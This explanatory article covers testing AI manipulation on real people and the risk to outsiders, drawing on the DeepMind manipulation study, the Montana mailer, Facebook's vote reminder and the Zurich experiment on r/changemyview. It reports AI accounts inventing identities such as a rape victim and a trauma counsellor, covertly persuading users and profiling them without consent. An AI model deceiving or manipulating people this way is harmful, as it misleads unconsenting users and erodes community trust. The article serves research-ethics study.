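# Testing AI manipulation on real people without affecting elections, markets or bystanders

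## What is an AI manipulation test, and how can it affect people outside it?

An AI manipulation test is a study of whether and how an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes what people think or do. Typically, volunteers talk with the system about a policy, an investment or a health product, and researchers compare their opinions before and after. AI companies run these tests to judge how risky a model is, and academic researchers run them to learn how influence works. But a test can show that a system influences people only if it actually influences some of the participants. If the conversation is about a coming election, a traded share or a dispute on a public forum, that influence may also affect people who did not agree to take part.

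### Persuasion, manipulation and two ways to measure them

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves the listener to weigh it. Manipulation can involve lying, but it can also use only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a flight.

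Carroll and colleagues put more weight on covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. Covertness is hard to test because a researcher who explains everything in advance, including the chatbot's hidden goal and the tricks it may use, removes much of what the test was meant to study. Researchers may therefore withhold some information until a debriefing, where they tell participants what they did, why, and which claims were false.

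Efficacy is how far an AI system changes people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often the system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A researcher can measure propensity from transcripts alone, by counting tactics such as appeals to guilt or false claims of urgency. The transcripts can even come from conversations with a synthetic respondent, a language model that answers as a human participant would. Measuring efficacy requires real people, because the researcher has to see whether their beliefs or behaviour change.

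The DeepMind results are evidence against using propensity to predict efficacy, which would have let researchers do most of this work without influencing anyone. On policy topics, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal, yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two versions influenced participants. This result covers one model and one set of topics, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the versions were equally persuasive. Still, a low count of manipulative tactics is poor grounds for calling a system unpersuasive.

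### One test from start to finish

In an invented example, researchers recruit 1,000 people through a website that pays for short online tasks. Each participant first rates, from 0 to 100, their support for charging drivers to enter a city's centre. A computer then randomly assigns half of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge, and half to a control group, where they might read a fixed text, discuss something unrelated or do nothing. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again. Some researchers also add a behavioural measure at this point, such as an offer to sign a petition. Finally, the researchers debrief the participants. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz.

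People's answers change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as reading the news or thinking harder the second time they are asked. With random assignment, these changes should affect both groups about equally, so researchers can attribute any difference between the groups to the chatbot if it is larger than chance would explain.

The interpretation of that difference depends on what the control group read. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably look stronger compared with a control group that read nothing. Carroll and colleagues consider it hard to choose a baseline whenever real people take part, because any interaction changes a person somewhat and the person causes part of that change.

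The example is a survey experiment, a randomised study in which recruited participants receive the treatment (here, the conversation) as part of a questionnaire. In a field experiment, researchers randomise the treatment in people's ordinary surroundings, for instance by having AI accounts reply to a random selection of a forum's users. The users may not know they are being studied.

### Reading the size of an effect

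Suppose the control group ends with an average rating of 50 and the chatbot group with 54. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. Expressing the effect in SDs lets researchers compare it with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale.

Percentage points measure the gap between two shares. If support for the charge rises from 50% to 58% of people, it has risen by 8 percentage points, or 16% relative to where it started. No fixed rate converts standard deviations (SD) into percentage points. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 would vote for the charge. A shift of 0.2 SD then raises the yes vote from 50% to about 58%. If only people above 80 care enough to act, the same shift raises their share from about 7% to about 10%, or 3 percentage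 points. Elections and markets depend on what people do, so the consequences outside a study depend on how many participants were close to a decision, which can't be determined from an average rating.

### How a test reaches outsiders

An outsider is someone who did not take part in a study but may be affected by it. Real-world contamination is any change a test causes outside the study, such as in an election, market or community. One can identify the main routes of contamination from how the tests work, before looking at any particular case.

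A test affects outsiders most directly through what its participants do afterward. In the example, 500 people talked with the chatbot, and an 8-point rise among them means 40 extra yes votes if their new opinions last until polling day and they vote as they answered. Forty votes would be negligible in a national referendum but could decide a local ballot. Similarly, participants who buy or sell a thinly traded asset after talking with a chatbot may change its price for everyone else who holds it.

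Participants may also repeat a striking statistic from a chatbot at dinner, without passing on the debriefing that corrected it. Effects on people who were not assigned to the treatment are called spillover, and they can also distort the study's results. If participants in the control group hear the chatbot's arguments second-hand and move by one point, while the treated group moves by four, the researchers will measure an effect of three instead of four. Researchers therefore have a scientific reason to prevent spillover between their own groups, but their data won't show spillover onto people outside the study.

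When the AI writes in public, its posts can stay online after the study ends. People who find them months later may think ordinary users wrote them, and may never see a correction posted elsewhere on the site.

Finally, a test produces material that other people can reuse, such as prompts that worked, models trained to persuade, and findings about which tactics succeed. Carroll and colleagues warn that experiments which reveal unknown human vulnerabilities could be information hazards, meaning knowledge that does damage by spreading. Yet other researchers need this material to check a result, and Akbulut and colleagues published theirs so that others could test other models. Reuse can cause harm even if the test had no participants, because a study of an imaginary election can still produce a prompt that someone later uses on real voters.

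An ordinary test cannot show how much influence reaches outsiders by each route, because researchers measure only the people they recruited. Akbulut and colleagues concede that a design built around one person and one chatbot only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

Harm to outsiders is also separate from harm to participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe two kinds of harm to the person in the conversation. Process harm comes from subverting the person's reasoning, even if the attempt at manipulation fails. Outcome harm follows when the person adopts a belief or takes an action against their own interest. A participant has normally agreed to take part, can leave, and is told the truth at the end, but an outsider has none of these protections.

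A test can harm its participants without harming outsiders, and it can also do the reverse. A chatbot that uses guilt to sell a made-up vitamin may distress a participant without affecting anyone else. A chatbot that gives accurate, fair arguments about a real ballot may leave participants unharmed, or even better informed, and still change the result for a whole town. Removing deception from a test therefore protects participants far more than it protects outsiders.

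### A map from 2023

Making a test more realistic tends to weaken this protection. Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions match those to which someone wants to apply the result. A conversation about a real vote in the week before polling day has fairly high ecological validity, but that is also when changing someone's mind is most likely to change how they vote.

Carroll and colleagues sorted manipulation studies by whether the user is real or simulated and whether the AI system is in actual use or a simplified stand-in. They rated how difficult various problems are for each of the four resulting types. The last two columns give their ratings for realism and ethics, where "high" means a serious problem.

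| Type of study | User | AI system | Difficulty: ecological validity | Difficulty: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live audit | Real | Deployed | Low | Medium |
| Sock puppet audit (researchers simulate the users) | Simulated | Deployed | High | Low |
| Lab-based user study | Real | Simulated or toy | High | High |
| Lab simulation study | Simulated | Simulated or toy | High | Low |

The laboratory study with real users scores worse on ethics than the live audit, probably because laboratory researchers cause the manipulation themselves, while auditors examine influence that a company's product already exerts. That ranking makes sense for participants, but it could well reverse for outsiders, since a live platform has many bystanders and a laboratory has few. Carroll and colleagues did not rate effects on outsiders separately.

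The map is also dated. Much of the 2023 discussion concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and their owners rarely give independent researchers access. Researchers can now place a commercial chatbot inside a questionnaire, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about invented investment funds and food supplements. The participants and the model were real, but there was no market that the conversations could affect. Researchers therefore also have to decide whether the thing at stake is real, which neither of the two choices from 2023 covers. Much of the scope for protecting outsiders depends on that decision.

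### Who asks for these tests

One reason to assess manipulation is European law. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Providers of the most advanced models must always assess all four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

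The chapter also commits signatories to evaluations whose results hold outside the test (external validity), which gives them a reason to prefer realistic conditions. These duties now have some force. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24.

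The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an experiment cannot ethically inflict such harm on volunteers. They measured small changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator of the larger risk. Anyone who uses such results to judge the danger to society has to extrapolate.

Google has gone furthest towards tests with people. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative said then that its new evaluations included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a threshold for models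 that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, in April 2025. The first version had tracked persuasion as a risk category alongside cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools and investigations of misuse. Critics objected to the removal, as Fortune (2025) reported. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

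OpenAI includes manipulation among the systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it maintains for legal compliance. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than evaluating models beforehand. This argument has some merit for organised influence campaigns, which investigators can recognise by their accounts and coordination. But monitoring looks like a weak substitute for measuring how effectively a model manipulates people. It can catch people misusing a model, but it has no control group, so it gives little idea of how many minds the model changed. By then, the model has also reached members of the public who never agreed to a study.

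## What happened when experiments reached real voters and forum users?

Academic researchers have also influenced members of the public who never agreed to take part in a study. In 2010, Facebook showed its users a reminder to vote. In 2014, political scientists mailed postcards to Montana voters, and in 2024 and 2025, researchers used AI accounts to argue with members of a Reddit forum. Only the Reddit experiment used AI, but the other two are relevant because an extra vote has the same effect on an election whether a postcard or a chatbot prompted it. Unusually, the Facebook researchers also estimated how far their influence spread beyond the people they treated.

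### The Montana mailer

In October 2014, Adam Bonica and Jonathan Rodden of Stanford and Kyle Dropp of Dartmouth sent postcards to 102,780 registered voters in Montana, which was about to elect two justices to its Supreme Court. The races were officially nonpartisan, and many people who vote in bigger contests leave such races blank. The researchers wanted to know whether more people would vote in them if they knew where the candidates stood politically.

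The postcard was titled "2014 Montana General Election Voter Information Guide" and carried the state's Great Seal, which the researchers used without permission. It showed the four candidates on a line from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The researchers worked out these positions from who had donated to each campaign, not from the candidates' decisions or statements. The card named researchers at the two universities as its funders and stated that it endorsed nobody. It also told voters to take it to the polls.

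*McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth* (2015), a decision by Montana's regulator, the Commissioner of Political Practices, describes the experiment's design. The researchers sent 64,265 cards to liberal-to-centrist voters in Democratic precincts and 38,515 to conservative-to-centrist voters in Republican ones. About 98,000 similar voters received nothing. The researchers planned to compare how many people voted in the judicial races in precincts with and without the cards.

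The researchers had considered the risk of changing the result. They chose these races partly because neither had been close in the June primary. They also sent more cards to liberals (64,265) than to conservatives (38,515) because they expected fewer liberals to vote, and they wanted the extra votes on each side to roughly cancel out. That required a card sent to a liberal to produce about 60% as many extra votes as a card sent to a conservative. Jeremy Johnson, a Montana political scientist whom the regulator hired to review the study, called the turnout assumptions guesswork.

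The primary results had also become a poor guide by October. Outside conservative groups eventually spent about $1.36 million on the race between Justice Mike Wheat and his challenger, Lawrence VanDyke. Johnson wrote in Good Authority's *Campaign experiment found to be in violation of Montana law* (2015) that Montanans were seeing heavy advertising that linked a sitting justice to Obama, who was unpopular in the state. By placing Wheat just to the right of Obama on their card, the researchers were repeating one side's campaign message, whether or not they intended to.

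The mailing went to 15% of Montana's 674,264 registered voters. Statewide, 373,831 people voted, and if recipients turned out at the average rate, about 57,000 of those voters had been sent a card. The Early Voting Information Center's *More on GlacierGate*, a critical commentary, suggested that as much as half of the voting population might have received one. That is too high, since recipients would have made up only 27% of voters even if all of them had voted. Wheat and the other incumbent, Jim Rice, kept their seats, but that doesn't show how many votes the cards changed or whom they helped.

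Complaints began on October 22, as the cards arrived. Two days later, Linda McCulloch, Montana's secretary of state, filed a formal complaint. On October 28, the presidents of both universities apologised in an open letter, asked voters to ignore the card, and wrote that "no research study should risk disrupting an election." Stanford paid $51,343 to mail the letter, which reached voters before election day, November 4.

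Jonathan Motl, the commissioner, issued his final decision in May 2015. The universities had argued that the card was purely informational and left any interpretation to the reader. Motl disagreed because the card discussed only candidates and voting, not issues, and because the researchers had aimed it at partisan precincts, where he expected people to vote for whichever candidate the line put nearest to them. He therefore classed it as express advocacy, an appeal to vote for or against particular candidates. This meant the mailing counted as campaign spending, which the universities had neither registered nor reported. Montana law has no exception for research.

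Motl, the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices, referred the case to the county attorney for possible prosecution, along with the separate question of whether using the seal amounted to impersonating a public official. He dismissed claims that the researchers had coerced voters or misinformed them about voting procedures. He noted that most such cases end in a negotiated fine and that the apology would count in the universities' favour. California's regulator had dismissed a complaint about another mailing by the same researchers.

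The ruling gives outsiders only limited protection, because Montana law would have let the universities spend any amount on the same postcard if they had registered and disclosed the spending. Disclosure would have shown Montanans who was trying to influence them, but the cards could still have changed the election result. Ethics review hadn't dealt with that risk either. Stanford's board never saw the project, and Dartmouth's saw only a smaller version planned for New Hampshire.

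The universities later seemed to back away from their apology. Stanford told the commissioner that the seal was the main reason it had agreed to send the letter. But a card without the seal would still have placed the same candidates on the same line and gone to the same voters.

### Facebook's reminder to vote

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook and researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran a randomised trial on every adult in the United States who opened the site (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

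The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to find out who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people whose message showed their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

Bond and colleagues put the direct effect at about 60,000 votes, less than the roughly 234,000 that 0.39% of 60 million people would give, because they counted only users they could match to a voting record. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the calculation. The effect among matched users is 0.0039 × 6.3 million, or about 25,000 votes. The records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.4 gives roughly 61,000 nationally. This assumes that the message had no effect on anyone the researchers couldn't match,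 which makes the estimate conservative.

Most of the estimated effect was spillover between close friends. Users had about ten close friends each, whom the researchers identified by how often the pairs interacted on the site. For each close friend who saw the message with faces, a person was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. This spillover accounted for about 280,000 of the estimated 340,000 additional votes. The total equaled 0.14% of the voting-age population. Some of the people influenced by friends had also seen the message themselves, so they were not all outsiders. But an experimenter who counted only direct effects would have missed four-fifths of the votes.

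These estimates are imprecise. The direct effect had a standard error of 0.17 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, or roughly 9,000 to 114,000 votes. The spillover estimate was larger than chance would normally produce, but not by a wide margin.

The message named no party or candidate, but it could still have helped one side if the people it brought to the polls leaned that way, for instance because the site's users were younger than the electorate. Bond and colleagues knew that small effects could matter, noting that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But we can't tell from a national total of 340,000 votes whether any particular race was at risk, because that depends on how many of the votes fell in a close district and how they split.

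All the Facebook users in the experiment took part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. The main text of the scientific paper does not mention consent.

Whether these votes count as real-world contamination depends on what Facebook would have done without the study. The experiment added 340,000 votes if Facebook would otherwise have shown no reminder. But if Facebook would have shown everyone the reminder anyway, the experiment only withheld all or part of it from 1.2 million people, which directly prevented fewer than 5,000 votes even if all of them were eligible and fully susceptible. The Montana researchers had no such defence, because nobody would have sent the postcard without their study.

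Facebook and its academic partners ran a similar experiment during the 2012 presidential election, as Jones and colleagues report. Only 1% of users received no treatment. The direct effect was smaller, at 0.24 points, and the researchers could distinguish it from chance only after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. They estimated that the experiment produced 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

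### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider or modify their view, they award it a "delta". The forum appeals to persuasion researchers because its members publicly record when they change their minds.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, whose names the university has withheld, used AI accounts to reply to these posts. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version read only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model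 trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

Sources differ on the number of comments. The moderators counted about 1,700, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. An archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The researchers told forum members that they had started with 34 accounts and that 21 were soon shadow-banned, making their posts invisible to everyone else. The remaining 13 posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with about 7,000 posts a day,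 which the researchers called negligible.

That share, about 0.2%, understates how exposed the people involved were. Each comment replied to a particular person who had asked for arguments, and anyone else reading the thread could see it.

Many of the comments included an invented life story. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 42.9% of the archived comments claimed some personal, social or professional identity. The archive doesn't record which version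 of the system wrote each comment, so we can't tell from it whether the personalised version invented more.

The researchers had promised to check the comments by hand. But the study plan, quoted in the political scientist Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed them to do so "before or shortly after" publication, so a harmful comment could be online before anyone had read it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment on Users* published the instructions for the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

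### What the Reddit draft found

Personalised AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum.

The results for the personalised and generic versions were too close to tell apart, with confidence intervals of 13% to 25% and 12% to 23%. The researchers profiled people without their knowledge, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, and this produced no clear gain in persuasion.

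The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because it had no randomised control group. The researchers randomised posts among the three AI versions, but human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Munger points out that few people will write as much as a language model, and that a made-up story can be fitted to the argument more freely than a true one.

Munger also objects that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, dropping those that were later deleted. If people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, this would inflate the success rate. Munger thinks it could explain the whole effect. By a rough calculation, it could explain much of the advantage, but probably not all of it. If the three versions had about equal numbers of posts, the 478 produced around 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted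 posts would have produced one, 70 out of 1,061 is nearly 7%, still about twice the human rate. A delta also records only what someone was willing to concede in a debate, which may not last or affect what they do.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and then told the forum on April 26. By then, the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning. The university also told the moderators that it could not block publication. It said the project's insights were important and its risks were minimal.

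The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended their decision not to ask members for consent. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators don't announce themselves, so a study done with consent lacks ecological validity. They added that members of this forum had asked for arguments against their views.

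The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that members had come to talk to other people and had not agreed to be experimented on or profiled. They also noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without involving unwilling participants. That example doesn't fully answer the researchers' argument, because an offline test can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. The moderators' stronger point is that an experiment on a community affects the community as well as the individuals in it.

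The researchers' argument seems a sound reason not to warn individual users, but it doesn't justify hiding the study from the moderators, who could have known about it without telling members which accounts were fake. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the forum to a school, where a researcher would ask the administration first. She would have required the moderators' permission, and afterwards a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. The moderators do help researchers who approach them beforehand, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). If asked, they would have turned this study down, and it could not have run there in this form.

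Secrecy didn't require the false identities either, because an undisclosed bot can argue about teachers' pay without claiming to have survived a rape. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled the study out as low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen it as a reviewer.

The damage to the forum is harder to assess. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The draft gives this worry some support. According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that the accounts' comments came from AI, so members now have reason to doubt that they can tell AI comments from human ones. But the researchers counted deltas, which don't measure trust.

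Reddit reacted more strongly than the university had. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The committee now plans to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

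Swissinfo reported that the canton's data protection commissioner was also considering whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers, mainly because of the profiling. It remains unclear whether the commissioner investigated, or what came of the university's internal inquiry and Reddit's demands.

The results became public even though the paper was withheld. The draft and the comments are circulating, and other researchers, including Jaidka and Ahmed, now study the archive.

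### Exposure, publicity and consent

| | Montana mailer | Facebook reminder | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 102,780 voters | About 60.7 million users | Authors of about 1,500 threads, plus an unknown number of readers |
| Where the content appeared | Private mailboxes | Users' own Facebook pages | A public forum |
| Did participants agree? | No | No | No |
| Did whoever ran the setting agree? | No | Yes, Facebook took part | No, neither the moderators nor Reddit |

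The number of people exposed is a poor guide to the danger for an election. Facebook reached almost 600 times as many people as the Montana researchers, but its estimated effect was 0.14% of the voting-age population, spread over a whole country. The Montana researchers sent their cards to 15% of one state's registered voters and focused on two races. The Reddit experiment did not involve an election, and the likely harm was to the people deceived and to the forum.

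Publicity matters most when researchers need to correct an experiment's effects. Stanford had the addresses of everyone who had received a card and could write to them before the election. Facebook's reminder went out on election day, which left no time for a correction. On Reddit, the researchers could have contacted the people whose posts they had answered, but nobody has a list of the people who only read the replies.

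Facebook's agreement did little to protect its users, because the company owned the site and helped run the experiment, so it was hardly independent. The moderators of r/changemyview were much better placed to protect users' interests independently, but the Zurich researchers wrote to them only after the experiment was over.

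## What do research rules say about harm to outsiders, and may research affect an outcome at all?

Universities usually rely on an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, to protect the people in a study. The committee can reject a study or demand changes before the work begins. US boards apply a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which gives outsiders little protection. Political scientists have added their own guidance, but they still disagree about whether research may change an election result at all.

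### Whom a review board protects

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other federal agencies apply the Common Rule to research that they conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. Some universities require board approval for all research on people, whoever pays for it. A company that funds its own tests generally falls outside the rule.

Under HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by communicating with them or by manipulating them or their surroundings. People also count if the researcher obtains private information that could identify them. Someone who talks with a chatbot and then fills in a questionnaire is therefore a subject. If the study affects a mayoral election, that person's neighbour has to live with the result but isn't a subject, because the researcher collects no information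 about the neighbour.

The definition may even leave out people whom researchers treat directly. If researchers send a chatbot's messages to every household in a town but measure the effect only from published vote totals, they have intervened in people's lives but arguably obtained no information about any individual. One scholar made a similar argument about the Montana mailing, though both universities and the state regulator rejected it. In 2016, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, recommended that boards treat such people as subjects in trials that randomise whole groups.

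Before approving a study, a board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The board also checks consent, privacy and whether subjects are selected fairly. It can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, does not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and would be impractical without the waiver. "Minimal risk" means any harm is no more likely or serious than what people meet in daily life or routine examinations.

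Political experiments tend to pass this test easily, since leaflets and online arguments are part of daily life. In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) remarks that the physical risk from a campaign flyer might be no worse than a paper cut.

Many persuasion tests don't need full review. One exemption covers surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour if the data are anonymous, could not damage the person if disclosed, or have adequate privacy protection. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect on the subjects. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot about tax policy would probably qualify. Researchers who mislead participants about the study's purpose can use this exemption only if the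 participants agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware.

These conditions concern only the participants, so a chatbot test can be exempt even if it takes place a week before a close election.

### The clause on long-range effects

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, a board also should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility. The aim was presumably to stop boards from blocking a study because they disliked what others might do with its findings.

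Suppose researchers discover that a chatbot persuades people best by making them feel guilty. If a political party later builds a guilt-inducing chatbot, the harm comes from applying the study's findings, and the board should not have considered it in its review. But if the study's own participants vote differently the following week, the conversations changed those votes directly, without anyone applying the findings. The votes would have changed even if the researchers had lost all their data.

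So the clause doesn't clearly tell boards to ignore a study's direct effect on an election, but it doesn't tell them to consider it either, and the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) similarly found that the criteria don't mention non-subjects but don't forbid boards from protecting them. It recommended that boards consider direct and immediate effects on individuals and communities.

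SACHRP separates these from remote effects by "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. If a participant in a vaccine study infects a relative, the illness is close to the research, but if the relative then has a rare reaction to an unapproved use of a drug, that reaction is remote.

None of the 15 examples in the committee's table involves an election, so applying the test to one takes some judgement. A participant's changed vote is close to the study, while the new mayor's decision to close a library is remote. A changed winner falls between them because it also depends on how everyone else votes. There is a good case for counting it, since researchers can foresee it and estimate how likely it is. The committee also counts infections, even though they too depend on other people's behaviour.

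SACHRP recommends that boards review risks to non-subjects only if those risks are greater than minimal. This threshold suits infections better than elections, where the harm may be small for each resident but affect thousands of them. The recommendations are advisory and did not change the regulation.

### The political scientists' standard

The American Political Science Association (APSA) addressed elections directly in its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which its council adopted in April 2020. Under this guidance, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of a political process without the consent of the people their research directly engages. APSA allows exceptions, for instance when a study poses minimal risk or examines powerful people and institutions.

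APSA's guidance gives two conditions for minimal social risk. The study must not be on a scale "liable to alter electoral outcomes", and it must not put false or misleading information into politics. APSA's example is a study that places Facebook advertisements copying real campaign material. A study that tells voters only facts can still be too large, but APSA doesn't specify a size limit.

Researchers should also consider whether they need consent from people whom a study affects indirectly, and should report any likely effects on politics when they publish. Permission from an electoral authority helps to justify a study but isn't enough on its own, because a corrupt authority might approve only experiments that help the government stay in power.

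An exception at the end of the APSA guidance may matter most for AI tests. It exempts laboratory experiments that measure behaviour in the laboratory from these concerns, even if "voluntary and informed participation" changes people's opinions and then their votes in a real election. Most survey experiments with chatbots are much like these laboratory experiments.

The exception is hard to defend for large studies. A participant's consent to having their own opinion changed doesn't cover everyone else in the district. APSA assumes that an effect on a real vote is unlikely, which is reasonable for a few hundred students but less so for several thousand voters in one district. Manipulation tests of any size may not qualify for the exception, because a participant who doesn't know the chatbot's hidden goal is not fully informed.

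APSA presents the principles as a non-binding aid to reflection and did not intend them as a basis for sanctions. But it tells political scientists that they cannot hand over their ethical responsibility to a review board.

### Should boards examine harm to communities?

Jeremy Johnson reviewed the Montana mailing for the state's regulator. In *Protecting the Community* (2018), he proposed that boards take on more of this responsibility by requiring researchers to explain how a study could affect the community where it takes place.

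Johnson's argument rests partly on how badly the existing system worked. Dartmouth's board exempted the earlier New Hampshire version of the project 12 days before the primary election. The board used a category meant for existing records and specimens, although the researchers were about to send voters new material. But he believes a board could well have approved the Montana study unchanged even if everyone had followed the procedure, because boards don't consider the community.

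A board can ask about elections, as the University of California, Riverside, had already shown with its *Guideline for Field Experiments and Elections* (2016). Under the guideline, researchers need a strong rationale for any method that may affect the outcome of a vote. They should consider using the smallest sample that will answer their question, and they must give voters factual messages. The university also strongly recommends partnering with community organisations or political groups.

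One objection is that boards already have too much to do. SACHRP acknowledges complaints about "mission creep", in which boards take on every ethical question an institution faces. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on ethics committees that review AI research, found that members are often unpaid and may lack the time or training to assess applications fully. The institute still recommended that committees ask researchers for a statement of their research's wider effects on society.

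A written statement is easy to write, but it is only as good as the forecast in it. The Montana researchers considered whether they would change the result and concluded that they would not, because neither race had been close in the primary and because of how earlier judicial elections in the state had gone. If a board had required a statement from them, it would probably have received the same forecast, even though outside spending had since changed one of the races. Johnson's proposal would therefore work much better if someone who understands local elections checked the researchers' assumptions.

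Research on online communities may need different oversight, since a university board is unlikely to know a forum's customs. Straub and Burton (2025), in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments*, observe that researchers have repeatedly called for new ethical guidelines for these experiments, but none have lasted. They propose involving users and platforms in governing the research. This would have given the moderators of r/changemyview a say before the Zurich experiment began.

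### Boards inside Google DeepMind and the UK government

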